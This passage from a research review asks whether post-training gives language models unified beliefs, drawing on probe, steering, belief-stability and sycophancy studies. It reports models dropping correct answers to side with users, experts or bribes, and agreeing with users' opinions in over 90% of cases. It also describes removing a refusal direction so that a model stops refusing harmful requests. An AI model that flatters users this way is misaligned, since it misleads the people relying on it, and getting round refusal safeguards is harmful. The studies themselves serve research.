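| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% | 79.9% | 84.2% |
| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |

The base probe was at most 2.3 points worse than the instruct model's own probe, and it was better in seven of the twelve comparisons. For Llama, the base probe was much more accurate on city statements when applied to the instruct model than when applied to the base model. Post-training may therefore have moved true and false statements about cities further apart along an existing direction, although the other topics show no consistent pattern of this kind.

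A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so the researchers also tested whether the direction affects answers. They added t to the activations for false statements, or subtracted it for true ones, and measured how far the answer moved. If D is the average of P("TRUE") − P("FALSE") over false statements, the effect is

(D after − D before) ÷ (1 − D before).

An effect of 1 means the model becomes certain the false statements are true. If D rises from −0.8 to 0.7, the effect is 1.5 ÷ 1.8, or 0.83. In Llama's instruct version, the effect ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 with the model's own direction and from 0.66 to 0.90 with the base model's. Across both families, the base model's direction did at least as well in 17 of 18 comparisons.

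This shows that the direction influences which label the model chooses. Du and colleagues measured only the "TRUE" or "FALSE" that followed the statement, but a belief should also affect other answers. A stronger test would be to push "Seattle is in France" towards true and then ask the model which currency a visitor to Seattle needs.

### Refusal and confidence

Post-training changes some directions, so the similarity of others before and after it is informative. Du and colleagues also computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. In Llama, the base model's refusal direction had little in common with those of the post-trained versions.

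Llama's instruct version refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its activations cut this to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left it at 95%. Adding its own direction made it refuse all harmless requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. In the SFT version, adding the base model's direction led to refusals of 85% of harmless requests, but removing it did not reduce refusals of harmful ones. Post-training thus changed the signal for refusing much more than the signal for truth.

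The source of post-trained models' greater confidence was harder to trace. One possible cause was a set of "entropy neurons", which have large output weights but barely affect which token ranks highest, so they work rather like the temperature setting. Du and colleagues identified them by taking the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights and picking the ten that changed the ranking of tokens least. The base and post-trained models had mostly the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, so the researchers ruled them out as the cause. However, they did not compare how strongly the neurons activate, which post-training could have changed.

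### What a shared direction supports

These results are good evidence that the ability to tell simple true statements from false ones largely predates post-training. A control experiment in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes it unlikely that the probes created the distinction themselves. The researchers trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals, using Llama-3.1-8B with either its pretrained weights or random weights. AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, was 1.0 with the pretrained weights and 0.50 to 0.58 with the random ones. Guessing gives 0.5.

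A direction shared by base and post-trained models is much weaker evidence about coherence. Base models have the direction and still contradict themselves, so it is not enough to make their answers agree. If post-training makes a model more coherent, it probably does so by changing how the network uses such signals, as Laubrock's results on negation suggest. Comparing directions does not measure how the network uses them.

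The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed standards for deciding when an internal signal counts as a belief. They look inside the network partly because the usual ways of measuring human beliefs do not work on language models. An economist can pay people according to the accuracy of their forecasts, but a model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four requirements, each of which a signal can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

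- Accuracy: the signal is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it respects logic and probability, and does not change when a sentence is reworded.
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding it works for every subject.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to output.

Du and colleagues' truth direction does well on accuracy and fairly well on use, since adding it changes the model's answer. Their results provide less evidence about uniformity, because all six topics consisted of short factual sentences. They provide almost no evidence about coherence, because none of the six sets in the probe test consisted of negated statements and the researchers did not check whether a probe's outputs for related claims were consistent.

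The accuracy requirement also limits the standards to settled questions, because researchers can't check a probe's accuracy on any others. Herrmann and Levinstein note that this excludes much of philosophy and economics, as well as future events. A probe that works on questions about capital cities might fail on questions about the morality of euthanasia, and researchers would have no agreed labels with which to detect the failure.

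### Whether probes generalise across negation

Negation is a simple test of coherence. A probe that tracks truth should rate "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as false whenever it rates "The earth orbits the sun" as true. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that two well-known kinds of probe failed this test on LLaMA 30B, a base model.

The researchers trained the first kind of probe, a small neural network, on labelled statements about several topics. It classified 81% to 83% of a new set of scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% of the negated versions of those facts. A probe that ignored the "not" would have scored a little under 20% on the negated versions, so the result suggests that the probes partly responded to the claim without the "not". Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies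 to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

The second kind of probe, contrast-consistent search, uses no labels. It receives a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and training minimises

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small when one of them is near zero, which prevents the probe from assigning 50% to every sentence. Training succeeded by this measure, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In one layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 99% and negated ones 1%. It had learned to detect the word "not", which keeps both terms small regardless of which sentence is true.

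Such a probe has nearly perfect negation consistency but no information about truth. Levinstein and Herrmann show that adding more coherence conditions would not fully solve the problem, because many other properties satisfy the same conditions. For example, the probability that a claim is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to one. Labelled data have a related weakness. Almost every true statement in a typical dataset is also widely believed and easy to look up, so a probe could be tracking any of these properties.

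Bao and colleagues replied that the fault lies mostly in the model, not the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about one topic and tested them on the negated versions, using base and chat models of several sizes. The table gives the number of topics, out of six, on which they judged the probes had generalised.

| Model | Base | Chat or instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 0 |
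| Llama-2-13B | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 | 6 |

The models differed from one another much more than the base and post-trained versions of each model did. Post-training added one topic in the largest model and none in the others. If a common direction for affirmative and negated statements is part of having coherent beliefs, Llama seems to acquire it mainly through better pretraining.

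The reply does not settle the dispute. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe that barely beat guessing could pass. They also did not test LLaMA 30B, and they kept to one topic at a time, whereas Levinstein and Herrmann trained across topics. Bao and colleagues suspect that weaker models have separate directions for affirmative and negated statements, and that these directions are closer together in stronger models. If so, the two results are compatible. They add that their probes may measure an overlap between truth and what people generally accept, which was part of the original objection.

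### One signal for truth or several

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that, in one important case, post-training makes a model's signal for truth less general, the opposite of what we should see if post-training unified the model's beliefs. Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. In the instruct version of Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others.

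The probes largely failed on what the researchers call sycophantic lying. The researchers asked a model science questions, then repeated them with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and named a preferred answer. The probe had to distinguish cases where the model switched to the user's answer from those where it kept its own. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth, except ethics, reached an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Qwen models showed a similar drop.

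Post-training therefore moved the signal for this kind of dishonesty further from the signal for ordinary truth. That counts against unification, but some of these answers may not be lies. A claim by someone with a doctorate in mathematics is some evidence about a mathematical question, so a model that switches its answer may have changed its view. A truth probe would then be right not to flag the answer.

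A probe trained on all the kinds of truth, including the sycophancy data, did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions exist side by side. They also steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 1,024 factual questions. Steering along specialised directions raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one by 0.05 on average, but steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The effects are small, but they suggest that the network may not use the general signal when it answers. Du and colleagues' direction did change answers, but it came only from plain factual statements and may be one of the more specialised kind.

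A simple instruction in the prompt to judge correctness also changed the truth directions in the early and middle layers, according to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026). For factual recall, the directions with and without an instruction were almost at right angles. Probes trained under differently worded instructions were closely aligned, so the presence of an instruction mattered more than its wording.

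Angles between directions can exaggerate such changes, because activations vary along fewer than a hundred of their several thousand dimensions and the other dimensions add noise. When Ying and colleagues compared pairs of probes, the ordinary angle explained 56% of the variation in how well one probe worked on the other's data. A version of the angle that gave more weight to the dimensions along which activations vary explained 98%. But the 2026 study of instructions also tested the probes directly, and several lost accuracy when the prompt changed.

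### How a belief fares alongside other beliefs

The studies so far examine single statements, or a statement and its negation. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) instead measures how stable a belief is given the other claims the model accepts or leaves open. It adapts an idea from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, for whom a belief is stable if it stays probable enough given any claim the person does not reject.

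The method has three steps. A probe first gives every statement a probability of being true, false or neither, where "neither" covers invented cases such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." The model counts as believing a statement if "true" is the most probable of the three, and as not rejecting it if the most probable is "true" or "neither". The threshold for belief, τ, is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements it believes. A second probe then estimates Pr(P | x) from the model's activations on sentences of the form "Given x, P." If X is the set of statements the model does not reject, the stability of a belief P is

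γ(P) = (number of x in X, other than P, with Pr(P | x) > τ) ÷ (number of x in X, other than P).

Suppose that the threshold τ is 0.6 and that a model gives both "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" a probability of 0.9. Each claim is tested against five other statements. The probability of the Paris claim stays above 0.6 given any of the five, so its stability is 1. The probability of the Oslo claim stays above 0.6 given four of them but falls to 0.3 given "Oslo is in Sweden", which the model has not ruled out. Its stability is therefore 0.8, which makes it the more fragile belief even though both claims started with the same probability.

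Dies and colleagues applied this to 12 instruct models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for word definitions. A belief's probability alone usually explained less than half of the variation in its stability.

They then tested whether more stable beliefs change less when challenged. They paired beliefs of nearly equal probability, asked the model whether each was true, and disagreed with its answer three times. The less stable belief in each pair moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. But the effects were small, and the 95% interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36. The score for movement also counts rises in confidence, so it does not measure how often a model gives in.

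### Belief stability in the matched base models

In an appendix, the researchers repeated the analysis on the 12 matching base models and found much the same structure. Again, beliefs about cities were generally the most stable, and the same beliefs tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models after allowing for probability. The typical correlation between two base models was 0.38 for cities, 0.31 for medicines and 0.26 for definitions, compared with 0.23, 0.30 and 0.31 for instruct models.

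Belief stability varied more among the base models than among the instruction-tuned ones, and the base models' probabilities were slightly less coherent. For beliefs that both versions of a model held, average stability was higher after instruction tuning in 28 of 36 comparisons. It was lower in some others, including Llama-3.2-3B on cities. The link between stability and resistance to challenge was weaker in base models. Dies and colleagues caution that base models have no training in multi-turn conversation and received the challenges as a plain transcript.

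This is modest evidence for belief unification, since beliefs persisted a little better alongside each other after tuning. But each version has its own probes, threshold and set of statements it does not reject, so a belief's score can change because of how it was measured. The instruct models also processed each statement inside a chat template. Many of the conditioning statements are unrelated to the belief, such as when a claim about one city follows a claim about another. A drop in the belief's score in such a case is closer to a failed paraphrase test than to a logical conflict.

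The absolute scores also depend on how the researchers estimate the conditional probabilities. Under a second method, almost all beliefs scored near 1, but their ranking stayed similar, with typical correlations of 0.71 to 0.81.

Another difficulty is that the probes learn from correct labels. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle does not believe them. Likewise, a probe's probabilities may not be the model's own degrees of belief, even after calibration. Dies and colleagues therefore treat them as estimates.

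Those estimates almost never fit together exactly. For each pair of statements, the researchers checked whether the probabilities of P, x and "Given x, P" could all come from one joint distribution. No more than 0.206% of pairs passed for any combination of instruct model and subject. The test is strict, partly because "Given x, P" cannot be more likely to be false than P alone. For example, a pair fails if P has a 1% probability of being false and "Given x, P" has a 3% probability of being false. The typical correction needed to make a pair coherent was only 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for definitions.

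A model could score perfectly on this test and still have incoherent beliefs, because the test covers only one pair of claims at a time. Suppose a model gave each of three claims a 50% chance of being true and was certain that any two of them had opposite truth values. Each pair would be coherent, but the three together would not, since at least two of the claims must share a truth value. Dies and colleagues did not test whether all of a model's probabilities are coherent together, in either base or instruct versions.

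## Whether answers survive pressure and instructions to take another view

If post-training gives a model settled beliefs, its correct answers should survive misleading pressure, and it should be able to present views it does not hold. Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia won't switch to Sydney because a stranger insists, but can explain why many people make that mistake. Neither ability alone shows that a model has settled beliefs, because a model that ignores its prompt would also resist pressure, and a model with no view of its own could argue whichever side a user requests.

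Larger post-trained models usually stick to known facts better than their base versions when a prompt endorses a wrong answer. But they may change an answer more easily when a user objects to it, and they are often worse at adopting another person's view.

### Pressure on facts a model knows

Factual sycophancy means giving up a correct, checkable answer under social pressure. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) measured it in 56 open-weight models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from a dataset that supplies plausible wrong answers, and each prompt offered the correct answer and one wrong one.

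To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, the researchers filtered the questions separately for each model. They kept a question only if the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one when the prompt contained no pressure, and also wrote the correct answer at least once in 20 free attempts. For the typical question that passed, the model was right 19 times out of 20, well above that minimum. The researchers also showed the options in both orders and averaged the results, so a preference for one letter could not decide the outcome.

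They then added 13 kinds of text to the prompt. Eight endorsed the wrong answer, and five were controls that mentioned a social fact, such as the user being a professor, without endorsing any answer. A "flip" is a change from the correct answer to the wrong one.

| Addition to the prompt | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| An expert endorses the wrong answer | 55% |
| A random person endorses it | 46% |
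| The user believes it, from very unsure to very sure | 17%, 24%, 34%, 47% |
| The user offers a reward for choosing it | 33% |
| Most people endorse it | 21% |
| Controls | under 1% each |

Some of these flips are defensible, because an expert's opinion is evidence and a user's confidence is weaker evidence. But one random person swayed the models more than a majority did, which is hard to justify on the evidence, and a bribe isn't evidence. A model might also treat the offer of a reward as an instruction to give the wrong answer, in which case the flip would be weak evidence of what it believes.

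### The effect of model size

De Marez and colleagues compared 23 pairs of base and instruct models of the same family and size, using each model's flip rate under the kind of pressure that changed its answers most often. The instruct version flipped less often in 17 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B.

Among the pairs below 7 billion parameters, instruction tuning typically raised the worst-case flip rate by 42 percentage points when it made a model worse, but lowered it by only 9 points when it helped. If resistance to pressure is a sign of unified belief, post-training does not reliably produce unified belief in small models.

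### Firmer answers and weaker pressure

A model can resist pressure because it strongly favoured the truth to begin with or because the pressure moved it very little. To separate the two, De Marez and colleagues define a truth margin,

S = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

Let S₀ be the margin without pressure and Sₜ the margin with it. The answer flips if S₀ is positive and Sₜ is negative. The difference between the two versions of a model under pressure is then

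Sₜ(instruct) − Sₜ(base) = [S₀(instruct) − S₀(base)] + [shift(instruct) − shift(base)],

where the shift is Sₜ − S₀. Suppose a base model starts with a margin of 1, which means a 73% probability for the correct answer, and pressure lowers it by 2. The margin becomes −1, the probability falls to 27%, and the answer flips. Suppose the instruct version starts at 5, or 99.3%, and the same pressure lowers its margin by 4. It ends at 1 and keeps its answer, although the pressure moved it twice as far.

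The real results resemble this example. On questions that both versions of a pair answered correctly without pressure, the flip rate was 23.3% for base models and 16.3% for instruct models. The typical truth margin was 10.75 higher after tuning, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 47,000. Pressure also typically moved the instruct models 2.67 further than the base models.

Uniform sharpening, such as lowering the temperature, cannot explain the lower flip rate. It multiplies all of a model's margins by the same factor, with and without pressure, so it changes no margin's sign and the same answers flip. The instruct models' margins were 3.9 times as widely spread as the base models', as sharpening would predict. But the typical margin, measured in standard deviations, was also 1.10 higher in the instruct models. On the same scale, sensitivity to pressure differed by only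 0.15, and the true difference could easily be zero.

Instruction tuning therefore increased the models' confidence in facts they had already learned, which supports belief unification, but did not make them detectably better at discounting bad reasons for changing an answer. It reduced flips by 9.1 points when the user stated a belief and by 6.3 points when the prompt cited other people. For bribes the reduction was 0.7 points, because tuning prevented 327 of the base models' flips but introduced 301 new ones. De Marez and colleagues warn that training a model to be less overconfident could remove some of the protection, because it comes from the larger margin.

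The paired comparison uses only 87 distinct two-option questions. The average benefit across models is also uncertain, because the effect is positive at some model sizes and negative at others. On the mixture-of-speakers view, a base model may flip its answer only because it predicts that an answer endorsed in a text will appear again later in that text.

### Claims in a prompt and objections in conversation

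Earlier studies reported that post-training makes sycophancy worse. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that both larger size and instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models more likely to repeat a user's opinion. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) tested 17 models in longer conversations and concluded that alignment training increases sycophancy, while larger size and reasoning training reduce it.

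Part of the disagreement comes from treating how models weigh sources and how firmly they hold their own answers as one behaviour. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026) compared four base models with nine checkpoints from their post-training. When the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every base model already deferred to it to some extent. The base models also ranked sources in the same order as their post-trained versions, deferring more to a professor, for example, than to someone who admitted to being usually wrong. Models therefore learn to weigh sources during pretraining, and post-training mostly changes how firmly they hold their own answers.

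The results were different when the model had already answered and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models largely kept their answers. Every post-trained checkpoint dropped correct answers more often than its base model did, even when the researchers compared answers held with similar firmness. If the user also named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. Disagreement alone was enough to change answers, and the firmness of the original answer made little difference, as we would expect if the models' uniformity were only on the surface. The base models may have kept their answers only because repeating the letter they had just given was the most likely continuation, so their steadiness does not necessarily show conviction.

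Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found the opposite for objections. They challenged correct answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals. In a second test, users described their background and beliefs, then asked the model to choose between two positions in politics, philosophy or language research.

| Model | Gave up a correct answer: base, SFT, final | Agreed with the user's opinion: base, SFT, final |
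|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 66%, 53%, 43% | 71%, 92%, 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78%, 61%, 68% | 72%, 80%, 94% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59%, 51%, 46% | 72%, 85%, 94% |

Yao and colleagues objected with one short message and read the probabilities of the option letters, whereas Yang and colleagues used rebuttals with reasons and citations and had another model grade free-form answers. In the second kind of exchange, a base model could lose track of the conversation and give a wrong answer without deferring to the objection. Both results could also be right if post-training makes a model better at answering a bad argument but more responsive to plain disapproval, though neither study tested this directly. The measure of belief stability described earlier only weakly predicts which answers will survive, since more stable beliefs moved only slightly less under challenge.

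In Yang and colleagues' tests, post-training made models give up fewer correct answers but raised their agreement with users' opinions to over 90%. A model with settled political views would disagree with many of these users, so the result suggests that the models have no such views or don't express them when they know the user's. In SmolLM3, the whole rise in agreement came during supervised fine-tuning, and in OLMo 3 more than half came during the last stage of reinforcement learning, so preference training was not the main cause.

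### Forbidding a model's preferred words

Pressure can also come from outside the prompt. In *Decoding-Level Taboo*, Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) blocked a model's most likely next token whenever it would start a new word. They set that token's probability to zero, so the model had to start with its second most likely token, but it could then finish the word freely. In harsher settings, they blocked the top two, four or eight tokens. The prompt did not mention the restriction, so the test does not depend on how well a model follows instructions.

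Kamijo and colleagues gave base and instruct models the same two worked examples and asked both to reason step by step. They then took the questions each model normally answered correctly and calculated the share it still answered correctly with the restriction. The table gives the results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Base, top token blocked | Instruct, top token blocked | Instruct, top eight blocked |
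|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 90% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 48% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15% | 45% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 16% | about 5% |

With eight tokens blocked, every base model kept less than 8% of its correct answers. The exception for Llama depends on model size. In a smaller test of the 70-billion-parameter version, blocking the top token reduced accuracy to 36% of its normal level for the base model and 75% for the instruct model.

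Instruct models did better in the other three families even though the restriction pushed them further from their most likely text. If a model gives its first-choice word a probability of 90% and its second 5%, blocking the first leaves a word 18 times less likely, which lowers the log-probability by log₂ 18, or 4.2 bits. A flatter model that gives them 40% and 20% loses only 1 bit. The instruct versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo lost more bits this way than their base models. So a milder disturbance cannot explain their advantage, and they do not depend on one memorised sequence of words.

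This advantage almost disappeared on TriviaQA, which asks for single facts. The base and instruct versions were close in every family, and the Llama base model kept 53% of its correct answers, compared with 45% for the instruct version. Base models could therefore recover a fact by another route about as well as instruct models, but were much worse at recovering a chain of reasoning. This fits the earlier evidence that models acquire most of their factual knowledge before post-training. It also suggests that post-training improves GSM8K results by making models better at recovering their reasoning, rather than by giving them a firmer belief in the answer.

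Task length may explain part of the contrast. Suppose each forced detour has a 5% chance of ruining a base model's answer and a 1% chance of ruining an instruct model's. After 20 detours, 36% of the base model's answers and 82% of the instruct model's would survive. After two detours, the figures would be 90% and 98%. A small difference in how well models recover from each detour would therefore be much easier to see in a long calculation than in a short factual answer.

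The restriction also affects the two tasks differently because it can miss numerals. It may therefore leave a numerical answer available, but it blocks the name that answers a trivia question, which usually has no alternative. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed on GSM8K, the cause was rarely a single arithmetic error. More often the model stopped making progress, and in one case it repeated "60/2 = 30. 30/2 is 15" and never gave a final answer. Failures like this show a breakdown in writing, and the model may still have treated the same claims as true.

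The test does not work on multiple-choice questions, because the answer letter is the start of a word and the restriction forbids the model's choice. On programming, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero, because code has no synonyms for words such as "return".

### Losing the other side of a dispute

A model that holds a view should also be able to say what its opponents would answer. Dierking and colleagues, whose one-sided training on cultural values came up earlier, measured this ability as well as the models' own preferences. Their 2,953 questions describe everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. They distinguish three things:

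- The default is the side the model takes when the prompt doesn't specify one.
- Steerability is the share of questions on which the model follows an instruction to take either side.
- Recognition is the share on which it can tell which answer belongs to which side.

Recognition matters because a model that fails to take a side may recognize the answer that side requires but refuse to give it, or may not recognize it at all. The steering instructions were as strong as possible and told the model that any answer inconsistent with the requested principle was wrong.

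The table gives averages for Llama-3.1 over 12 training runs, one for each side of six value disputes. The third column shows the effect of further training on recognition questions alone.

| | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

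The models came to favour the trained side early in training, then gradually lost the ability to follow instructions to take the other side. On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too, so refusal explains only a small share of the loss. This is a bad sign for unification, because acquiring a belief shouldn't stop anyone from identifying the opposite one. A model that picks the same option under either instruction behaves as if it had learned a reflex.

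But the models still argued mostly for the side they had not been trained to take when the researchers removed the options and asked them to defend it in their own words. They almost never chose that side's option in a multiple-choice question. Another model rated the written answers on a scale where 4 means neutral and 7 means full agreement with the requested side, and the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12.

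A model can, however, become less steerable while getting better at matching answers to groups. Dierking and colleagues also trained models on a second dataset, the majority positions of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans in American surveys. Steerability on political questions fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

Dierking and colleagues use "base model" for whatever checkpoint their training starts from, so their experiments do not compare base and post-trained models in this report's sense. Their GPT-4.1 mini was OpenAI's released assistant, and they do not specify which versions of Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 they used. The training was also deliberately one-sided, so the results show how strong training towards one view can affect a model, but not how much steerability ordinary assistants have lost.

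### Base and instruct models asked to follow someone else

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) provide the missing comparison with true base models. They collected more than 90 tasks in which a model must adapt to new information in its prompt, such as by predicting a person's answer to a survey question from their other answers. They tested the base and instruct versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. To be fair to the instruct models, they tried three prompt formats and kept the best result.

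On tasks where the examples in a prompt had to override what the model would otherwise say, instruction tuning made accuracy significantly worse in 35 of 76 comparisons and better in 7, and made no significant difference in 33. On eight ordinary tests of ability, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. So the instruct models could still learn from examples in a prompt, and their difficulty was specific to the first kind of task.

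Many of the losses were small. When the models predicted individual answers to the World Values Survey, accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4% for Gemma and from 41.1% to 40.6% for Qwen. These drops are much smaller than the near-total loss in Dierking and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, though predicting a stranger's answers is also a different task from following an explicit instruction.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may create strong expectations that are hard to override with examples. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, report a similar effect for facts. When the prompt contradicted something the model had memorised, the model's reliance on the prompt rose early in instruction tuning and then fell as training continued. Together with the larger truth margins that De Marez and colleagues found, this raises the possibility that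 relying more on its own answers helps a model resist false claims but also makes it slower to accept true corrections or adopt a user's point of view. A model with a unified set of beliefs should be able to resist false claims without these drawbacks, because it could distinguish a claim it should reject from a view it only needs to represent.

### A stable default alongside other views

A model can have a strong default and still take another side when asked. After Dierking and colleagues' recognition training, the default stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions, yet steerability rose above its original level, even though the training included no instructions to take a side. Some of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks, since the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording. But the recovery also appeared in open-ended answers, where the average score for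 following instructions reached 6.63, above the original 6.28.

The strength of the training also affects whether a model can still take the other side. In the reward-training formula given earlier, a smaller β keeps the trained model closer to its starting point. When Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, the default moved almost entirely to the trained side at every setting. Steerability and recognition stayed above 80% with β at 0.5, but both fell below 25% with β at 20. The stronger training added almost nothing to the default and removed most of the model's flexibility, so a model can have a strong default without losing the other side.

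Of the outcomes in these studies, this combination is closest to what belief unification predicts, since people with firm views can usually describe and even argue for the alternatives. The combination is also compatible with surface uniformity, because a model could give the default answer without any deeper commitment to it, just because nothing in the prompt points elsewhere. The spread of the defaults to new subjects, described earlier, favours unification. But in one of the 12 runs, training on recognition alone cut the default from nearly all questions to 35%, so at least that default was easy to dislodge.

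The experiments also put each question in a separate prompt, so they could not show whether a model returns to its own view after arguing for another, as belief unification predicts. Researchers could test this directly by asking for the model's view, instructing it to argue the opposite, and then asking a related question with no instruction, all in one conversation.
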